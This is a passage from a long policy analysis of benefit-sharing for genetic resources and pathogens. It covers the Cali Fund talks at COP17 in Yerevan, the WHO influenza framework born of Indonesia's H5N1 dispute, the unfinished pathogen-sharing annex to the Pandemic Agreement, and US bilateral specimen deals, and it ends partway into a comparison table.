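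The first payment of this kind came in 2018, twelve years after governments adopted the contract. Nunhems, a Dutch vegetable seed company, paid $119,083 on sales of ten varieties. The treaty's benefit-sharing fund had a target of $116 million for 2009 to 2014 and fell far short. The fund still relies mostly on donations from governments such as Norway's.

The Nunhems payment alone was almost 17 times what the Cali Fund had collected by October 2026, so a binding contract seems to help. But it helped very little because the duty to pay applied to so few sales.

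Governments began trying to fix this in 2013. Under one proposal, a company would subscribe by paying a small percentage of its seed sales every year for access, whatever it did with the material. This resembles the Cali terms, except that a company would have to subscribe to get the seed. Other proposals would have extended the system from a list of 64 crops and forages to all plants used for food and farming. Talks collapsed in 2019, partly over sequence data, and a meeting in Lima in November 2025 also ended without agreement on the reforms.

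Sequence data weakens the Plant Treaty's contract in the same way it weakens Nagoya contracts. A breeder who can find a useful gene in a database and edit it into an existing variety may never need to order the seed. Over time, breeders could get more of what the subscription offers without paying for it.

### The conference in Yerevan

When the Parties to the Convention met in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026, public money was also short. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that developed countries had missed their target of providing at least $20 billion a year for nature by 2025, which made a fund financed by companies more attractive.

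On 28 October ministers met to settle the remaining disputes over the fund. In a letter published as the COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation on the Item 11-Digital Sequence Information on Genetic Resources (DSI)*, the conference's president asked whether the mechanism should start operating at once or wait for more refined rules. He also asked whether companies could base their contributions only on products that use sequence data, whether the fund should issue certificates before the next conference had reviewed them, and whether it should use the experts' formula to divide the money.

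The president then submitted a draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, that mostly favoured starting. The draft kept the indicative rates of 1 percent of profit or 0.1 percent of revenue. A new working group would consider alternatives, including payments based on particular products and services, and report to the next conference, in Quito in 2028. Governments and others would submit views on what counts as direct or indirect "use" of sequence data, a question the 2024 decision had left open.

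Under the draft, the fund's steering committee could issue annual certificates on a transitional basis, apparently only to companies that paid at the indicative rates. Governments would report what they would have to change domestically to give a certificate legal effect. A company could therefore get a certificate before knowing whether Brazil or any other country would accept it.

The draft also set out an interim formula for dividing the money, which would apply only if the fund reaches $150 million and only until the Parties adopt a permanent one. Half would go to developing countries and countries with economies in transition. They would share 20 percent of this half equally and 10 percent according to income per person, with poorer countries getting more. The remaining 70 percent would depend on an index of each country's importance for biodiversity. The other half of the money would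 go to indigenous peoples and local communities, with 90 percent of it reserved for those in developing countries and countries in transition.

At exactly $150 million, each half would be $75 million. If 140 countries qualified, the equal share would give each about $107,000, and communities in those countries would receive $67.5 million in total. The money for communities could go through governments or directly to institutions that the communities choose. Direct payment would avoid some of the disputes over representation that arose with Hoodia and rooibos, but national law could still limit such payments.

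A threshold for spending makes sense when half the fund is worth about $3,500, but it also creates a circular problem. Vishaish Uppal of WWF-India told AFP that companies' main concern is the lack of safeguards on how their money will be used. The fund could best reassure them by paying for some good projects, but under the draft it could not do so until companies had contributed about 21,000 times as much as they had so far.

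Carbon Brief reports that countries approved all the major negotiating texts in Yerevan. The final decision on sequence data may differ in detail from the president's draft, but under that draft the rates would have stayed indicative until at least 2028. Donors were more willing to give than companies. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists announcements of nearly $2 billion in new biodiversity funding, including $560 million for two multilateral environmental funds. This money may help conservation a great deal, but it is not a share of what companies earn from genetic data.

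Some campaigners fear that provider countries will give up control in return for a fund that never pays. The CBD Alliance, a network of civil society groups, said in the *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17* (Forest & Finance, 2026) that the mechanism "must not become another route for extracting, digitising and commercialising genetic resources" without consent or fair benefit-sharing. The draft did preserve each country's right to make its own rules. If the fund stays empty, more countries may follow Brazil and charge companies directly. Companies would then have more reason to want a certificate protecting them from national claims, though governments would have less reason to accept one.

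## Indonesia's influenza viruses and the 2011 sharing framework

While the Cali Fund depends on companies volunteering to pay, makers of influenza vaccines, drugs and tests have paid the WHO about $350 million since 2012 under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework (PIP Framework). Governments adopted the framework in 2011, following negotiations that began after Indonesia refused to keep supplying samples of a deadly influenza virus without a guarantee of vaccine in return.

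### From a patient's swab to a vaccine strain

Influenza viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers need recent samples. A network of laboratories coordinated by the WHO has collected them since the 1950s. The network, now called the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System, included 151 national influenza centres in 127 countries by mid-2023, according to the WHO progress report *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2023).

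A national centre tests swabs from patients and sends unusual viruses to one of a few WHO collaborating centres, which have more advanced equipment. Scientists there work out how far the virus has changed and whether existing vaccines and drugs would still work. If a new vaccine may be needed, the network makes a candidate vaccine virus, usually a hybrid that carries the surface proteins of the dangerous strain but grows well in eggs or cell cultures. Manufacturers get it on request, grow it in bulk and check the strength of each batch with reagents from other laboratories in the network.

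The WHO recommends strains for seasonal influenza vaccines twice a year, once for each hemisphere. Companies that sell these vaccines therefore depend on the network even when there is no pandemic. Before 2011, they owed nothing to the countries that had supplied the samples.

### Indonesia's refusal

H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people but kills many of those it does infect. According to *Viral Sovereignty* (Hong 2018), Indonesia reported 116 human cases from July 2005 to December 2007, more than any other country, and 81 percent of the patients died. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 samples to the WHO network after learning that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain.

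Indonesia feared it would be unable to get the vaccine. In Intellectual Property Watch's *Indonesian Avian Flu Stance Reveals Potential Weakness In Global System* (2007), an official complained of an "unfair mechanism". The official said companies could use the samples but could make enough vaccine for only a small part of the world's population, and nothing guaranteed poor countries any of it.

Indonesian officials later set out their position in *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (2008). They appealed to a country's sovereignty over its biological materials, a principle the Convention on Biological Diversity had recognised for genetic resources in general. They also wanted to know what the network did with the samples and wanted poorer countries to share in the results.

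Their opponents argued that the International Health Regulations, the WHO's binding rules on outbreaks, required countries to share viruses without conditions. This was doubtful, because the regulations require governments to report "public health information", which the lawyer Gian Luca Burci, writing in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (Morich, Strobeyko and colleagues, 2026), reads as not covering samples.

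The safety objection was stronger. Without Indonesian samples, scientists could not tell whether the virus was becoming better at spreading between people, and could not keep candidate vaccines up to date. A 2007 newspaper editorial, republished by Science Chronicle (2015), said this justified scientists' anger at Indonesia, but added that Indonesia "has a point as well".

Mike Leavitt, the US health secretary, accused Indonesia of wanting royalties. He said in April 2008 that paying for samples was "not a line we want to cross". According to the Taipei Times (2008), an adviser to Health Minister Siti Fadilah Supari told reporters that Indonesia did not want money. The adviser said it wanted a system that would make future pandemic vaccines accessible to developing countries, perhaps a trust that could buy in bulk or get lower prices for poorer buyers.

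The critics were right about the danger, and Indonesians were among those most exposed to it. But free sharing would not have solved Indonesia's problem. When a different influenza virus, H1N1, caused a pandemic in 2009, rich countries had already reserved most of the early vaccine.

Indonesia also had leverage that Guinea lacked after a laboratory published the sequence of Guinea's Ebola virus. H5N1 kept changing, so an old sample could not replace a new one, and nobody else could supply the strains infecting Indonesians. The WHO announced understandings with Indonesia in February and March 2007, but Supari insisted on new terms before sending more samples, and Leavitt was still complaining a year later. In May 2007 the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, passed a resolution linking virus sharing to benefits for the first time. People's Health Movement (2018), a network of health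 activists, describes the four years of talks that followed as often tense.

### The contracts and their menu

WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework* (2011) recognises countries' sovereignty over their biological resources and puts the sharing of viruses and the sharing of benefits "on an equal footing". Governments adopted it as a resolution, and most of their own duties are recommendations. They "should" send viruses from human cases quickly, and they "should urge" companies to transfer technology and charge poorer countries less. The binding commitments are in two kinds of contract.

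One is a standard contract under which laboratories inside the network pass viruses to each other and agree not to seek patents on the material. A country that sends a virus consents to these terms, and to the network giving the virus to outsiders who accept the other contract.

The WHO negotiates that contract separately with each outside recipient. Companies may still patent the products they develop, but a maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs has to choose at least two commitments from this menu:

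- donate at least 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine to the WHO as it comes off the production line
- reserve at least 10 percent for the WHO to buy at affordable prices
- donate an agreed number of courses of antiviral treatment
- reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms
- license it without royalties, either to those manufacturers or to the WHO

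Makers of other products, such as test kits, choose one commitment from a similar list. Universities and other recipients have only to "consider contributing".

A footnote to the model contract allows the vaccine percentages to range from 5 to 20. Adam Strobeyko, who reviewed the signed contracts for Morich and colleagues, found that many vaccine makers had agreed to donate 8 percent and reserve 2 percent for sale to the WHO. A company that made 500 million doses would donate 40 million and sell the WHO 10 million. If it accepted both options at 10 percent, the WHO would get 100 million. Strobeyko thinks the smaller package is arguably within the contract's flexibility, although 2 percent is below the 5 percent minimum. A company that takes this package does not have to license anything.

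Negotiating each contract takes time, and waiting for signatures slowed some shipments of virus. The WHO now lets laboratories ship first, with a notice that the recipient must sign the contract or cancel its request. This is sensible for public health, but it means a company can receive the virus before it has agreed what it will provide in return.

### The yearly payment

Companies that use the network also make an annual payment, called the partnership contribution, whether or not they have received a pandemic virus. The total equals half the network's running costs, which were about $56.5 million in 2010, so it was set at $28 million a year. It rose to $33.7 million in 2025.

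The WHO sends a questionnaire each year to identify the companies that should pay. The 2011 text did not set out how to divide the payments among them, and the WHO was still discussing a formula with the industry in October 2012, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *At WHO, Pharma Suggests Payment Plan For Influenza Virus Use* (2012). Companies now pay according to their sales of seasonal influenza products. If payments followed sales exactly, a company with a fifth of the market would owe about $6.7 million a year.

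This makes the contribution closer to a user fee than to a share of profits. As with the Cali Fund, payment does not depend on tracing a product to a particular sample. The money goes to the WHO rather than the supplying country, and the WHO spends it on preparedness according to need, mainly in developing countries.

### Cash and laboratories

WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*, published in 2026 for the Framework's anniversary, gives the latest totals. Only some of these benefits have been delivered.

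| Benefit | Latest total | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Payments from companies | $350 million | Received by the WHO |
| Countries helped to prepare | 86 | Work done or under way |
| Share of future pandemic vaccine production | About 11 percent | Due in a pandemic |
| Courses of antiviral treatment | Up to 5 million | Due in a pandemic |
| Diagnostic kits | 250,000 | Due in a pandemic |

Companies have paid reliably, though not always on time. Suerie Moon, writing with Morich and colleagues, calculates that the WHO has received 97 percent of what it expected. By June 2023 the WHO had collected only 68 percent of the payments due for 2022, but it had eventually collected at least 97 percent for every year from 2013 to 2021.

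Most of the preparedness money goes to laboratories and disease surveillance, which accounted for $19.4 million of the $30 million budget for 2022 and 2023. The rest covered areas such as drug regulation, vaccination plans and public communication. In the 18 months to June 2023, 104 countries used a WHO shipping fund to send 328 consignments of influenza viruses or patient samples to collaborating centres. Bhutan and the Maldives gained recognised national influenza centres. In Myanmar, the money helped pay for an early-warning system in areas affected by conflict, according to WHO's *PIP Update January* (2025).

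The sums are modest: divided equally among 86 countries, $15 million a year would come to about $174,000 each. Anne Huvos, who heads the Framework's secretariat, acknowledges in *Message From the Head of the Pip Framework Secretariat* that the funds are limited and supplement other money. The WHO reports mostly on activities, such as trainings held and plans written, so it is hard to tell how much better prepared these countries are. By mid-2023, it was holding $76.7 million of the money it had collected in reserve for responding to a pandemic.

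The payments have not made every country share every virus. In 2022, only four of the seven countries with human cases of animal influenza (57 percent) shared viruses with the network, down from 80 percent the year before. With so few countries, one or two can change the percentage a lot, and a laboratory cannot always recover a usable virus from a patient.

### Vaccine that nobody has had to deliver

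No influenza pandemic has occurred since governments adopted the Framework, so no company has had to hand over pandemic vaccine. In 2023 the WHO estimated that the contracts covered more than 420 million doses, or about 10 percent of future production. Most H5N1 vaccines require two doses, so this might protect 210 million people, less than 3 percent of the world's population. Even so, the WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* puts the amount secured at about four times the pandemic vaccine available in 2009, presumably meaning available to the WHO.

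The WHO has signed more than 100 contracts, but the total is less informative than it looks because most are with universities and research institutes. In an earlier count, these institutions held 76 of 93 contracts, and 29 of the 76 had offered some benefit, usually training. Vaccine supply depends on a few manufacturers. By mid-2023, the WHO had contracts with all six of the largest, seven of ten medium-sized ones and one of 16 small ones.

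The 2011 text also called for a physical stockpile of 150 million doses of H5N1 vaccine, which relied on donations from manufacturers. Of these, 50 million were to contain the first outbreaks and 100 million were for developing countries once a pandemic began. The WHO's anniversary totals list only promised production, with no such stockpile. *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* describes the contracts as creating a "virtual" stockpile. This avoids storing vaccine that may expire or fail to match the pandemic strain, but it leaves no doses ready to contain a first outbreak.

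Companies might also have legal grounds not to deliver. Some contracts have broad force majeure clauses, which excuse a party from its obligations during extraordinary events. Strobeyko cites research by Michelle Rourke showing that some of these clauses cover pandemic influenza. The promise to deliver applies only in a pandemic, so the event that triggers it could also excuse the company from keeping it. Many details are in confidential term sheets, so outsiders cannot tell how many doses this puts at risk.

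Even a willing company may be unable to ship vaccines, because the government of the country where the factory stands could block exports until its own citizens have been vaccinated, as India did for a time with COVID-19 vaccines in 2021. The WHO's contract with the company does not bind that government. Some contracts provide for arbitration, but a ruling might come long after the doses were needed. Strobeyko considers it unrealistic to expect the WHO to sue large companies routinely.

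In *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole*, Hampton (2023) argues that the WHO has failed to secure enough from manufacturers, and that public health should abandon access and benefit-sharing altogether. Her doubts about the vaccine promises are reasonable, but they apply less well to the cash payments, which have been arriving for over a decade. A country that gave up the contracts would also still need some other way to get timely access to vaccines.

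### Why companies pay

These payments are unusually large compared with those under the Plant Treaty. The treaty's benefit-sharing fund raised $36.9 million from 2009 to mid-2025, and Moon reports that only $0.8 million came from users of the shared seed system. Influenza companies pay about 40 times as much in a single year as those users paid over the whole period.

The WHO can easily identify and invoice nearly every manufacturer that should pay. It counted 32 makers of influenza vaccines and antivirals in 2023, and the largest few dominate the market. Each can see that its main competitors are paying too. The Cali Fund's potential payers are spread across several industries and have no assurance that their competitors are paying.

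These companies also need the network again every few months. A seasonal vaccine sells only if it matches the viruses in circulation, and manufacturers rely on the WHO's laboratories to track them. The 2011 text sets no penalty for refusing to pay, but a company that refused would risk damaging its relationship with the organisation that coordinates its supply of strains. The payments also benefit the companies, because better laboratories in Bhutan or Myanmar give them better information about which viruses are spreading.

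The PIP Framework does not cover seasonal viruses, although sales of seasonal products determine what each company pays. The market for these products is large and steady. Moon cites an estimate of $9 billion for seasonal influenza vaccine in 2025, so the total yearly contribution is less than 0.4 percent of vaccine sales. That is a higher rate than the 0.1 percent of revenue requested from companies for the Cali Fund, though it applies to a much narrower range of products. The low rate may help explain why companies accept the PIP charge, but it cannot explain why they pay it and don't pay into the Cali Fund.

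Companies were probably more willing to sign the vaccine contracts because no pandemic was under way. A company that signs before a pandemic promises a share of vaccine it may never have to make. Once a pandemic starts, governments compete for every dose, and 10 percent of production could be worth billions of dollars. Because the contracts were signed in advance, their most valuable promises remain untested.

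### Influenza only, and only physical samples

The contracts cover physical material, such as patient samples, live viruses and some genetic material extracted from them, but not sequence data. Governments could not agree in 2011 on how to handle sequence data, so they asked the WHO's director-general to consult experts.

Companies can therefore use published sequences to bypass these contracts, as they can with Nagoya contracts, but for now this loophole is fairly small. Hampton notes that all the major influenza vaccine makers have signed, and their promises still apply if they switch to using sequence data. The greater risk is a new company whose technology starts from a sequence, especially if it becomes an important supplier in the next pandemic.

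In 2019 governments closed a related gap by requiring a manufacturer that pays someone else to work with network viruses on its behalf to sign its own contract. According to Health Policy Watch's *WHA Strengthens Benefit Sharing System For Pandemic Flu Vaccine Development*, the United States accepted the change but insisted that the Framework does not and should not cover genetic material, by which it apparently meant sequence data.

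The Framework also covers only influenza viruses with pandemic potential, so it gave the WHO no claim on COVID-19 vaccines. Companies began designing those vaccines from a genetic sequence that Chinese scientists published in January 2020, before most laboratories had a sample of the virus.

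## The unfinished pathogen-sharing annex to the Pandemic Agreement

Britain began vaccinating people against COVID-19 on 8 December 2020. The first delivery from COVAX, an international scheme meant to supply both rich and poor countries, reached Ghana eleven weeks later. By the end of 2021, about 70 percent of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated, while fewer than 10 percent of people in low-income countries had received at least one dose.

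The WHO and two vaccine funding bodies, Gavi and CEPI, ran COVAX. They planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, enough for about a fifth of the population of each participating country, but delivered just over 900 million. Rich countries had ordered from manufacturers before COVAX had the money to compete with them. COVAX also relied heavily on one Indian company for vaccines, and India stopped most vaccine exports for much of 2021. COVAX had delivered almost 2 billion doses when it closed at the end of 2023, but many arrived after the worst shortages were over.

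Helping to make a vaccine did not guarantee a country early access to it. A South African factory bottled Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, and in 2021 the company shipped millions of those doses to Europe while South Africa was still waiting for most of its own order.

On 24 November 2021 South Africa told the WHO about a new variant, later named Omicron. Within two days Britain, European Union governments and the United States had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa. Dutch scientists then found Omicron in samples taken in the Netherlands before South Africa's report. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for being good at genetic sequencing.

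### What Article 12 promises

The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Article 12 sets up the Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing system (PABS). Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens with pandemic potential and receive benefits "on an equal footing". Unlike the 2011 influenza framework, PABS covers sequence data.

The treaty text, which "The World and Japan" Database (2025) reproduces, is most specific about a "pandemic emergency", the highest level of alert under the International Health Regulations. In such an emergency, each participating manufacturer would give the WHO "rapid access targeting 20%" of its real-time production of vaccines, treatments and tests. It would have to donate at least 10 percent of its production and reserve the rest of the 20 percent for the WHO at "affordable prices", with flexibility for the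 manufacturer's nature and capacity. Only the donation has a fixed minimum, and the treaty does not mention sales at cost, though news reports often describe the terms as 10 percent donated and 10 percent sold at cost.

"Real-time" means the WHO would get its share as the products are made. A company that produced 50 million doses in its first month would owe at least 5 million that month, even if rich countries had ordered all 50 million. Manufacturers made roughly 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine in 2021, so a 10 percent donation would have come to about 1.1 billion, more than COVAX delivered that year from all sources.

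That calculation assumes that every manufacturer takes part, but the treaty leaves the definition of "participating manufacturer" to the annex. It also assumes that governments allow the doses to be exported. The treaty says the annex must facilitate exports, but elsewhere in the treaty governments only "recognize the importance" of keeping emergency trade measures targeted and temporary. The treaty would not stop another round of travel bans either, because it states that the WHO has no authority to make countries accept travellers.

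### Why nobody can sign the agreement yet

Under Article 31, the agreement opens for signature only after the World Health Assembly has adopted the PABS annex. It then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. The 2023 high-seas treaty also needed 60 and took about two and a half years to enter into force, so an annex adopted in May 2027 might not apply until around the end of 2029.

All parts of the system must also start at the same time, so governments cannot begin sending samples in 2027 and leave the vaccine contracts for later. Under TRIPS, by contrast, developing countries had to deliver first. The disadvantage of a simultaneous start is that everything else in the agreement, including a new supply network for emergencies, also has to wait. Cullinan (2026), in *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*, reports that Americo Zampetti, the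 EU's chief negotiator, complained that the agreement was being "kept hostage" by an ideologically driven annex.

The treaty gives governments few ways to enforce promises against each other. A dispute goes to arbitration only if both sides agree in writing, and the body that will oversee implementation must be "non-punitive". The WHO's contracts with companies may therefore be the only enforceable commitments, which helps explain why negotiators have argued about them for so long.

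### The missed deadline and the new one

Negotiators began work on the annex in July 2025 and were due to finish before the May 2026 Assembly. The main groups asking for stronger benefits are the Africa Group and the Group for Equity, a 33-country alliance that includes Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa. In December 2025 more than 80 developing countries submitted draft standard contracts. The EU and other industrialised countries wanted a different system, and the final session before the Assembly ended on 1 May without an agreement. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, a series of reports for a German political foundation, writes that the groups were still too far apart.

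On 22 May the Assembly gave negotiators another year. It also expanded their mandate to include developing "legally binding contracts to be negotiated and signed with WHO", which makes it harder to fall back on voluntary promises. The South Centre (2026) welcomed the extension but said the talks could have ended sooner if negotiators had based them on developing countries' proposals.

In July the Africa Group and the EU each presented a complete model. In September negotiators worked on which pathogens to cover and what a country must do when it finds one. They met again from 2 to 13 November and still did not reach agreement, though Brazil's co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits. Further rounds will follow in January, February and March 2027, according to APA's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). The target is now the Assembly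 of May 2027.

### Which pathogens countries must share

Negotiators broadly agree that the system should cover pathogens on a regularly updated list, plus new ones that meet certain criteria. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing for the campaign group Third World Network in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, describes a dispute over whether to define the covered pathogens as "including" these two categories or "comprised of" them. Most developed countries prefer "including", which would leave room for other pathogens. Many developing countries want "comprised of", so that they know exactly what they must share and which products companies must provide in return.

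Countries also disagree about how soon governments should report a pathogen. Many, particularly developed countries, want governments to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. The EU worries that a government might find a dangerous virus and keep quiet because nobody is ill yet. Other governments want to do a national risk assessment first, because the new viruses scientists find in remote animal populations sometimes pose no immediate risk to people.

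Both concerns are reasonable, but a risk assessment without a deadline could delay a warning for weeks. Notification also burdens a country much less than handing over samples, though South Africa's experience with Omicron shows that it can still be expensive. A short deadline for notifying the WHO and a separate process for sharing material would address much of the EU's concern without requiring every country to ship every virus immediately.

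### Registering and tracking users of sequence data

Under the Africa Group's "federated model", samples and raw sequence data would stay with the country that provided them or with a host it chose. If a laboratory in Uganda sequenced a new virus, a German vaccine company that wanted the data would register, accept a data access agreement and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. Each sample and sequence would carry a permanent identifier so Uganda could see where its data had gone.

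The EU's "hybrid model" would build on existing laboratories and databases and offer several routes to access. It would also use identifiers and binding terms for WHO-recognised databases. According to Buder, the two sides disagree about whether users should have to register before seeing the data and whether they could download raw data. Article 12 does not settle this, because it requires negotiators to address both traceability and open access.

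Open databases let scientists start work immediately, as they did with COVID-19. But registration need not be slow. GISAID requires users to identify themselves and accept its terms, and it still became the main database for sharing COVID-19 sequences. Its terms concern credit and cooperation, though, and a company might hesitate much longer over a contract that commits 10 percent of its production.

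It is less certain whether registration would give developing countries much leverage. *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026), by the director of the campaign group KEI, argues that companies can get pathogens from other sources and that tracking every use of a sequence may be impractical. Pakistan, speaking for the WHO's Eastern Mediterranean countries, replied to this kind of argument in November, saying that being able to find a sequence somewhere is different from having "timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access".

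Love is probably right about a pandemic that has already begun. Unlike the H5N1 strains that Indonesia withheld, a virus that spreads easily will soon infect patients in countries outside the system. Access is most useful in the first weeks, or when companies repeatedly need new samples. This is a good reason to get manufacturers to sign before an outbreak, as influenza vaccine makers did, instead of relying on threats to withhold a particular virus.

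Love would instead enforce benefit-sharing when companies seek approval for their products or sell them. A European regulator or health ministry could require a vaccine maker to have a WHO contract, and nobody would need to prove which sequence the company had used. This would work well if governments with large markets agreed to it. But a small African country that refused to approve a vaccine would mainly hurt its own people, so the poorest countries would depend on European governments to use their market power on others' behalf.

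### Contracts before access

Cullinan's *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (2026) reports that almost every regional group that spoke at the opening of the September talks asked for standard contracts with manufacturers, and describes the EU as opposed to them. But the EU's July model includes binding contracts, so the disagreement is narrower than that suggests. The two sides differ over who must sign, when, and how much of the contract the annex should specify.

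Developing countries want the annex to include standard contracts, signed before pathogens are shared. Indonesia, speaking for the Group for Equity, rejected Zampetti's description of this as a "transactional approach". "There is nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to," its delegate said.

Alternatively, the annex could set minimum requirements and leave the WHO to negotiate each contract later. The EU and other industrialised countries argue that blanket obligations from the earliest stage of research would slow science, burden small companies and encourage users to get their data elsewhere. The concern is greater if "manufacturer" is defined broadly. Munoz Tellez (2025), of the South Centre, quotes a Group for Equity definition that covers academic institutions and nonprofit organisations that develop products, as well as companies.

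The loopholes in the WHO's individually negotiated influenza contracts are an argument for standard contracts. The EU's point about early research is also fair, since a university laboratory has no vaccine production to donate. As a compromise, researchers could accept light terms when they register, including a promise that anyone who takes a product to manufacture will sign the full contract. Companies would then know their obligations in advance, and provider countries would not have to start bargaining after they had shared the data.

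The drug industry wants fast access to pathogens with as few conditions as possible. In its 2022 Berlin Declaration, the industry's international federation offered to reserve part of real-time production for vulnerable people in poorer countries, with financial help from rich ones. Companies therefore accept setting products aside, but they are much more opposed to compulsory technology transfer, and argue that weaker intellectual property rights would discourage vaccine research.

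### Smaller outbreaks, technology and payments

The 20 percent target applies only in a pandemic emergency. For a public health emergency of international concern, a lower level of alert, Article 12 requires the annex to contain "options" for access to products. Between 2009 and 2024 the WHO declared eight of these emergencies, and only influenza in 2009 and COVID-19 became pandemics. The others included Ebola, Zika and mpox, and several of them mainly affected poorer countries.

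According to Ramakrishnan, some developed countries wanted access to pathogens that could cause these smaller emergencies without committing to provide products during them. A developing-country delegate told Third World Network that countries would not accept a duty to share samples on those terms. Mpox shows that poorer countries can get products later than rich ones in an emergency. The WHO declared an emergency in August 2024, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, at the centre of the outbreak, received its first donated vaccine three weeks later. Rich countries had been using the same vaccine since 2022. Slow approvals, including the WHO's own, caused part of the delay.

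Manufacturers have a reason to resist setting aside a fixed share of production in every emergency. The market for an Ebola or mpox vaccine is small and unpredictable, and a company that has to donate a tenth of its output may decide to make something else. For these vaccines, stockpiles that governments or donors pay for would probably help more than a percentage of production, which could amount to very few doses.

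Developing countries also want non-exclusive licences and mandatory technology transfer. A factory in Senegal or South Africa would give African governments some protection if other countries blocked exports. But the treaty requires only that the annex include "options" for licences and for technology transfer "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as "willingly undertaken". Under a separate article, governments must promote or incentivise technology transfer "as appropriate", which is even weaker than the similar duty in TRIPS. A clause in a company's contract would be stronger because the company controls the technology. But if companies can choose which benefits to provide, they will probably offer doses instead, as many influenza vaccine makers did.

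Governments have agreed that the system will involve annual payments, but the treaty sets no amount. Developing countries want manufacturers to pay a subscription. Unlike an influenza vaccine maker, a maker of coronavirus or Ebola vaccines might need nothing from the WHO for years, so it would have less reason to keep paying unless its contract required it.

### What the American agreements require

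The United States announced its withdrawal from the WHO in January 2025 and takes no part in the PABS talks. It has been negotiating separately with countries that receive its health aid. *America First MOU Bilateral Global Health Agreements* (2026), by the American health policy organisation KFF, describes these deals as plans for 2026 to 2030 under which American aid falls and the partner government promises to spend more on health.

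Some countries also signed a specimen-sharing agreement. The model text, which Bass, in *First look*, published in full, has these main terms:

- The country begins sharing samples and data on new infectious diseases within five days of an American request.
- The US government can pass them to as many as ten American companies or other organisations to develop tests, vaccines or treatments.
- If a product comes "primarily" from the country's material, the United States will give its request priority "immediately behind" American needs.
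- The United States will make "best efforts" to supply the product at or below the price it pays itself.
- The agreement lasts 25 years, and a country that fails to share may lose its health aid.

The benefits depend on available funds, and the two governments can settle disagreements only by consulting each other. Either side can leave with a year's notice once the wider health deal has ended, but the partner country has no general right to leave before then. The United States can keep using anything it has already received. Joining a WHO system would not release the partner country from its duties.

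*Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals* (2026) found that at least 11 African countries had signed specimen agreements, and examined seven of the agreements. Its publisher, Public Citizen, is an American consumer group that campaigns for wider access to medicines. The group is critical of the deals, but it compared the texts clause by clause. All seven kept most of the original wording. Mozambique, Nigeria and Uganda negotiated a requirement that the United States tell them when it passes on samples, though their agreements also dropped the limit of ten recipients. Uganda also won a promise that the United States would "facilitate access proportional to country needs".

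Other governments refused. Kenya, the first African country to sign a health deal, said it had not signed a specimen-sharing agreement, according to Devex's *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal*. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Kenyan courts halted the wider deal over its health data provisions, and Zimbabwe rejected its own deal.

ISS Africa's *Trump’s African health strategy falters* reports that Zambia's health financing deal with the United States was due in December 2025 but stalled after the United States linked it to access to copper and cobalt. Zambia held out for months and signed on 8 October 2026, after the two governments had removed the clauses on specimens and patient data. *US, Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact* (Zimba, 2026) reports that the United States is to contribute $1.52 billion over five years and Zambia $975 million.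 The Zambian government said it would negotiate over minerals separately.

### Separate deals and collective bargaining

Critics mainly argue that separate deals let companies bypass the WHO. An American company could receive a Ugandan virus from the US government without signing a benefit-sharing contract. European companies would then ask why they should donate a tenth of their production when American competitors do not have to, the same problem that has kept the Cali Fund nearly empty. A few such deals would create this loophole, because one country's sample may be enough to design a vaccine. All seven countries whose agreements Public Citizen examined belong to the Africa Group, which is asking the WHO to impose much stricter terms than those countries have accepted from Washington.

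The damage may be smaller than this implies. American companies can already use public sequences, and they will still want to sell in countries that join the WHO system. Governments might also reduce it by acting together. Public Citizen suggests that they share data with the United States only through common databases, though the model agreement is ambiguous about whether this would require American consent.

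A government that signs can argue that its clinics need money now, and that the WHO system offers nothing yet and may not for another three years. allAfrica's *U.S. and Zambia Sign Global Health Partnership* (2026), a State Department press release, promotes the Zambian deal as a path to self-reliance. For a country whose HIV programme depends on American funding, signing quickly may be the responsible choice. But the money largely continues existing aid to these countries at a declining level, and KFF reported in November 2026 that implementation had yet to begin.

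The bilateral deals don't deliver vaccines any sooner, because neither system provides a dose until companies have developed a product. The American promise also applies only to products that come mainly from the partner country's own samples. Being next in line after the United States could still be valuable, because the United States had opened COVID-19 vaccination to all adults by late April 2021, long before most people in low-income countries could get a dose. But the United States could decide that its domestic needs included boosters or a reserve, and the partner country would have no way to challenge that decision.

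Zambia's experience weakens the claim that countries had to give up samples to get the money. It waited about ten months and secured the funding without the sample-sharing clauses. Not every government could have done the same. Zambia has minerals that the United States wants, and other countries may have had less time before their clinics ran short. Countries that signed earlier could now ask for Zambia's terms, but their agreements still tie aid to sharing samples.

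## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The nine cases differ greatly in size. The Uruguay Round changed trade rules for most of the world, while the Hoodia agreement bound one research institute and one people. The table compares the cases on five questions. It counts a government that opens its market or a company that supplies a product as paying.

| Case | Was it binding? | Was it quantified? | Who had to pay? | Leverage left to recipients | Who measured delivery? |
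|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uruguay Round market access | Yes | Precisely for textiles, loosely for farm goods | Importing countries' governments | WTO complaints | WTO bodies and other members |
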